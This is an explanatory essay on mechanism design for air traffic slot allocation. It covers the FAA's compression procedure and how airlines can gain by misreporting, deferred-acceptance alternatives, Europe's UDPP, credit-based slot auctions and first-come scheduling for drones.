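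The proof counts an airline as better off only if at least one of its flights lands earlier and none lands later. It also leaves out the airline's right to rearrange its flights afterwards. *Incentives in Landing Slot Problems* (Schummer and Abizada, 2017) shows that this right can let an airline gain by lying. In the paper's example, slot 1 is empty and belongs to an airline with no flights left. North has a flight in slot 2 that can't use slot 1 and a more urgent flight in slot 4 that can. South has a flight in slot 3 that can also use slot 1.

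If North is honest, South's flight moves up to slot 1, and North ends up with slots 2 and 3. North puts its urgent flight in slot 2 and its other flight in slot 3. If North falsely claims that its flight in slot 2 could use slot 1, it gets slots 1 and 3 instead. It then puts the urgent flight in slot 1, one slot earlier than if it had been honest, and the other flight still lands in slot 3. If airlines had to put their own flights in the best order before compression and couldn't rearrange them afterward, no such lie could help one flight without hurting another. But the FAA lets airlines rearrange their flights at any time.

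Hiding a cancellation can pay too. Schummer and Vohra give an example with three airlines, here called North, South and East.

| Slot | Owner | Flight in the slot | Earliest slot the flight can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North | Empty | |
| 2 | South | Empty | |
| 3 | North | Empty | |
| 4 | East | East's flight | 2 |
| 5 | South | South's first flight | 4 |
| 6 | North | North's flight | 4 |
| 7 | South | South's second flight | 1 |

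Only South's second flight can use slot 1, so if North releases that slot, North gets slot 7 in return, which is useless to it. South then trades its empty slot 2 for East's slot 4 and moves its first flight there. North's flight moves up only to slot 5.

If North pretends that slot 1 is still in use, South needs slot 2 for its second flight and has nothing to trade with East. East's flight moves into North's slot 3, and North gets slot 4. North's flight lands one place earlier than it would have if North had reported truthfully, while East's flight and both of South's land one place later. To do this on purpose, North would have to know a lot about its rivals' flights. Schummer and Vohra leave open how often such chances arise.

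In another of Schummer and Vohra's examples, two airlines would each prefer an empty slot that the other owns, but compression gives one of these slots to a third airline whose flight is next in the schedule. They propose an alternative called TradeCycle, which looks directly for mutually beneficial trades. Under TradeCycle, no group of airlines could all do better by trading their original slots among themselves. It gives the same protection against false arrival times as compression does, but airlines can still sometimes gain by hiding cancellations.

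### Why the FAA doesn't ask for delay costs

The FAA's procedure takes no account of how much a delay costs each flight. Schummer and Abizada study what would happen if it did, still without payments. They require the result to be Pareto optimal, so that no other schedule would help one airline without hurting another, and individually rational, so that no airline does worse than with its initial slots. They prove that under any such rule an airline can sometimes gain by each of the following:

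- delaying a flight on purpose, or claiming that it will be late
- misreporting its delay costs
- withholding an empty slot

Each problem arises even if the airline can't misreport anything else.

One of their examples shows why. South has flights in slots 1 and 5, and North has flights in slots 2, 3 and 4. Moving South's second flight up to slot 4 would save South $300 and cost North $300. To compensate North, South can let one or both of North's first two flights land before its own first flight. Each flight it lets ahead costs South $100 and saves North $400.

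| | North's gain | South's gain |
|---|---|---|
| South's first flight moves back one place | 400 − 300 = 100 | 300 − 100 = 200 |
| South's first flight moves back two places | 800 − 300 = 500 | 300 − 200 = 100 |

Only these two schedules meet both requirements, so the rule has to pick one. If it picks the first trade, North can claim that moving up its flight in slot 2 is worth only 150 dollars. That trade then appears to leave North 150 dollars worse off, so the rule has to pick the second. If it picks the second, South can claim that each lost place costs it 200 dollars. That trade then appears to cost South 100 dollars overall, so the rule has to pick the first. Either way, one airline can get the trade it prefers by lying. The airlines are in effect bargaining over a price in slots, much like the owner of a place in a first-come queue who holds out for more money.

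Schummer and Abizada see this as a partial justification for the FAA's practice. Airlines can't misreport delay costs that the FAA doesn't ask for, and each airline can still use its private knowledge when it rearranges its own flights.

They then design rules that use only the information the FAA already collects. These rules adapt *deferred acceptance*, a procedure that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962 for matching students to colleges.

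1. Fix an order of priority among the airlines for each slot in advance.
2. Offer every slot to the airline that owns it. Each airline keeps the earliest slots that its flights can use, one per flight, and turns down the rest.
3. Offer each rejected slot to the next airline in that slot's order. An airline that accepts it gives up a slot that it no longer needs.
4. Continue until no airline that could use a rejected slot is left to ask. Each airline then arranges its flights among its slots as it likes.

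Under these rules, an airline never gains by reporting a cancellation late, even if it can later reclaim and use the slot it hid. Late reporting never lets any flight land earlier, and may make some land later. When an airline cancels a flight, every remaining flight lands at the same time or earlier, so airlines also have the right incentive when deciding whether to cancel.

Schummer and Abizada prove that no individually rational rule of this kind can always stop airlines from gaining by falsely reporting delays or deliberately causing them. Under deferred acceptance, though, an airline can speed up one of its flights this way only by slowing down another. The schedule also isn't always Pareto optimal, because some trades that would help two airlines depend on unreported delay costs.

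### European airlines prioritise their own flights

When demand exceeds capacity in Europe, a central body, the Network Manager, assigns slots in order of planned arrival time. This *first planned, first served* rule minimizes total delay but treats a minute of delay as equally costly for every flight, even though a half-hour delay may make dozens of passengers on one flight miss their connections and none on another.

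The User-Driven Prioritisation Process (UDPP) lets airlines act on such differences without revealing their costs. Gasparin, Castelli and colleagues (2025) describe its two main features in *A User-Driven Prioritisation Process implementation and optimisation for ATFM hotspot resolution*.

- An airline can rank its flights, and the Network Manager rearranges them among the airline's own slots. Exaggeration is pointless because the ranking compares the airline's flights only with each other.
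- An airline can protect a flight by asking for an earlier slot that it doesn't own, if it gives up an even earlier one that it does. For example, an airline with slots 2 and 9 can move its second flight to slot 6 by giving up slot 2. The flights in slots 3 to 6 each move up one place, and the airline's first flight goes to slot 9.

Airlines might still misstate the slots they want if they submitted requests directly, so the Network Manager works out the requests itself from the priorities.

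Gasparin and colleagues simulated 1,000 periods of congestion at major European airports, using real traffic patterns. Under first planned, first served, delays cost airlines 1.05 billion euros in total. UDPP cut this by 34 percent. An operator that knew every airline's costs could have cut it by 61.5 percent, or by about 57 percent if it had to leave no airline worse off. Most of the possible saving could therefore be achieved without making any airline worse off, but nearly half of it requires trades that UDPP doesn't allow.

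Small airlines gain very little because they have few flights to rearrange. In a typical period of congestion, 83 percent of airlines had three flights or fewer, and together they bore about a quarter of the costs. The simulation assumed that all airlines take part, know their delay costs exactly and choose the best priorities, so actual savings would probably be smaller.

In 49 of the 1,000 cases, UDPP made some flights later than expected, by about four minutes on average. This stopped when flights could use slots up to five minutes before their planned arrival, which European practice already allows.

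Part of the system is already in use at Paris Charles de Gaulle and seven German airports, including Frankfurt and Munich, according to *Impact of cost approximation on the efficiency of collaborative regulation resolution mechanisms* (Gurtner and Bolić, 2023). More complex versions were still under development at the time.

### Trading slots between airlines

Letting airlines trade slots could help the small airlines, but it brings back the incentive to misreport. Payments could remove that incentive. *An Incentive Compatible, Efficient Market for Air Traffic Flow Management* (2013) proposes prices for landing slots that equal VCG payments. But airlines have avoided such markets. Schummer and Vohra list several possible reasons, including the risk that airlines would hold on to slots to sell them and that flights to small towns would lose out to bigger ones.

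European researchers have therefore looked at credits. *An Auction-Based Mechanism for a Privacy-Preserving Marketplace for ATFM Slots* (2022) describes the SlotMachine project, in which airlines bid credits for earlier slots and receive credits for giving up good ones. They also state how far their other flights could move back. The platform finds a schedule without showing airlines each other's costs, which removes one reason to withhold delay costs, but airlines still have a reason to exaggerate them. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, which runs Europe's air traffic research programme, concluded that the platform was feasible and that the next step was real swaps between several airlines.

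Another European project, BEACON, tested how such schemes work when airlines act in their own interest. BEACON's *D5.1 First tactical model and results* (2022) found that two of them, including one with credits, became less efficient when simulated airlines acted strategically instead of honestly. According to the project's official summary, CORDIS's *Behavioural Economics for ATM Concepts*, strategic behaviour and biased decisions could severely reduce the gains from trading between airlines, which made it hard to do better than letting airlines rearrange their own flights.

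Even honest airlines would have trouble with such a scheme because they would probably describe their costs to the operator with only a few numbers. Gurtner and Bolić find that the resulting errors leave little room to improve on UDPP.

Kim, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Auction Mechanisms in a Closed-Credit Economy*, are more optimistic. In their scheme, if capacity falls by a quarter in an hour when an airline has ten slots, the airline is entitled to 7.5. The operator raises the price of a slot, in credits, until airlines want no more slots than are available. An airline that takes nine slots pays for 1.5, and one that takes seven is paid for half a slot. Airlines can spend their credits in later hours.

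Using credits instead of money does not avoid the impossibility results. Kim and colleagues prove that no scheme of this kind can always be efficient, leave no airline worse off, protect the credits of airlines that don't trade, and at the same time make truthful reporting the best choice, even on average. Their scheme doesn't guarantee truthful reporting, but it limits what an airline can gain by lying. It splits the airlines into groups, finds a price in each, and charges everyone the lowest. An airline's gain is then at most a fixed amount times the probability that its lie changes this price. Using more groups may lower that probability, but it also makes each group smaller and easier for one airline to influence.

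A simulation of one day at San Francisco, with 591 arrivals and 52 airlines, compared the auction with rationing by schedule followed by compression. It tested four ways of handing out the initial credits.

| | Current rules | Credit auction |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cut in capacity: total cost | $72,200 | $25,900 to $42,500 |
| Severe cut in capacity: total cost | $6.08 million | $5.00 million to $5.65 million |
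| Severe cut in capacity: cancelled flights | 30 | 31 to 51 |

After the severe cut, the lowest total cost came with the most cancellations. The simulation counts only refunds as the cost of a cancellation, which leaves out crews and aircraft stranded in the wrong place. It also assumes that airlines bid according to their true costs, so it can't show whether the savings would persist under the strategic behaviour that BEACON found so damaging. After the mild cut, the best results came from giving more credits to airlines with higher delay costs. Airlines would have a reason to exaggerate those costs if the operator had to ask for them.

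### First come, first served for drones

European Union rules for drone traffic use first-come, first-served, as Friedrich and colleagues note. A drone operator can't gain by exaggerating its delay cost, because operators don't report one. But the rule also ignores urgency. Suppose two operators request the same stretch of airspace and one drone has to wait a minute. Waiting costs 1 dollar a minute for a drone carrying a parcel and 6 dollars for one carrying a blood sample. If the parcel operator's request comes first, the drone with the blood sample has to wait, and the delay costs 6 dollars instead of 1.

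A first-come queue can also encourage a different kind of misreport. Under rationing by schedule, an airline's place depends on a timetable from before the storm, so nothing it reports on the day can improve that place. In a first-come queue, an operator gets a place by requesting one, so a drone company that isn't sure when it will fly may book several slots early and cancel the extras late, or not at all. US officials had a similar worry about airlines, and a 1996 government memo discussed the incentive to create extra flights just to hold slots. A fee for unused bookings would discourage extra requests without requiring anyone to report a delay cost.

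A company with many drones could recover some of the lost value if the rules let it swap its own bookings, as airlines do under UDPP, but a hospital with a single drone would have nothing to swap.
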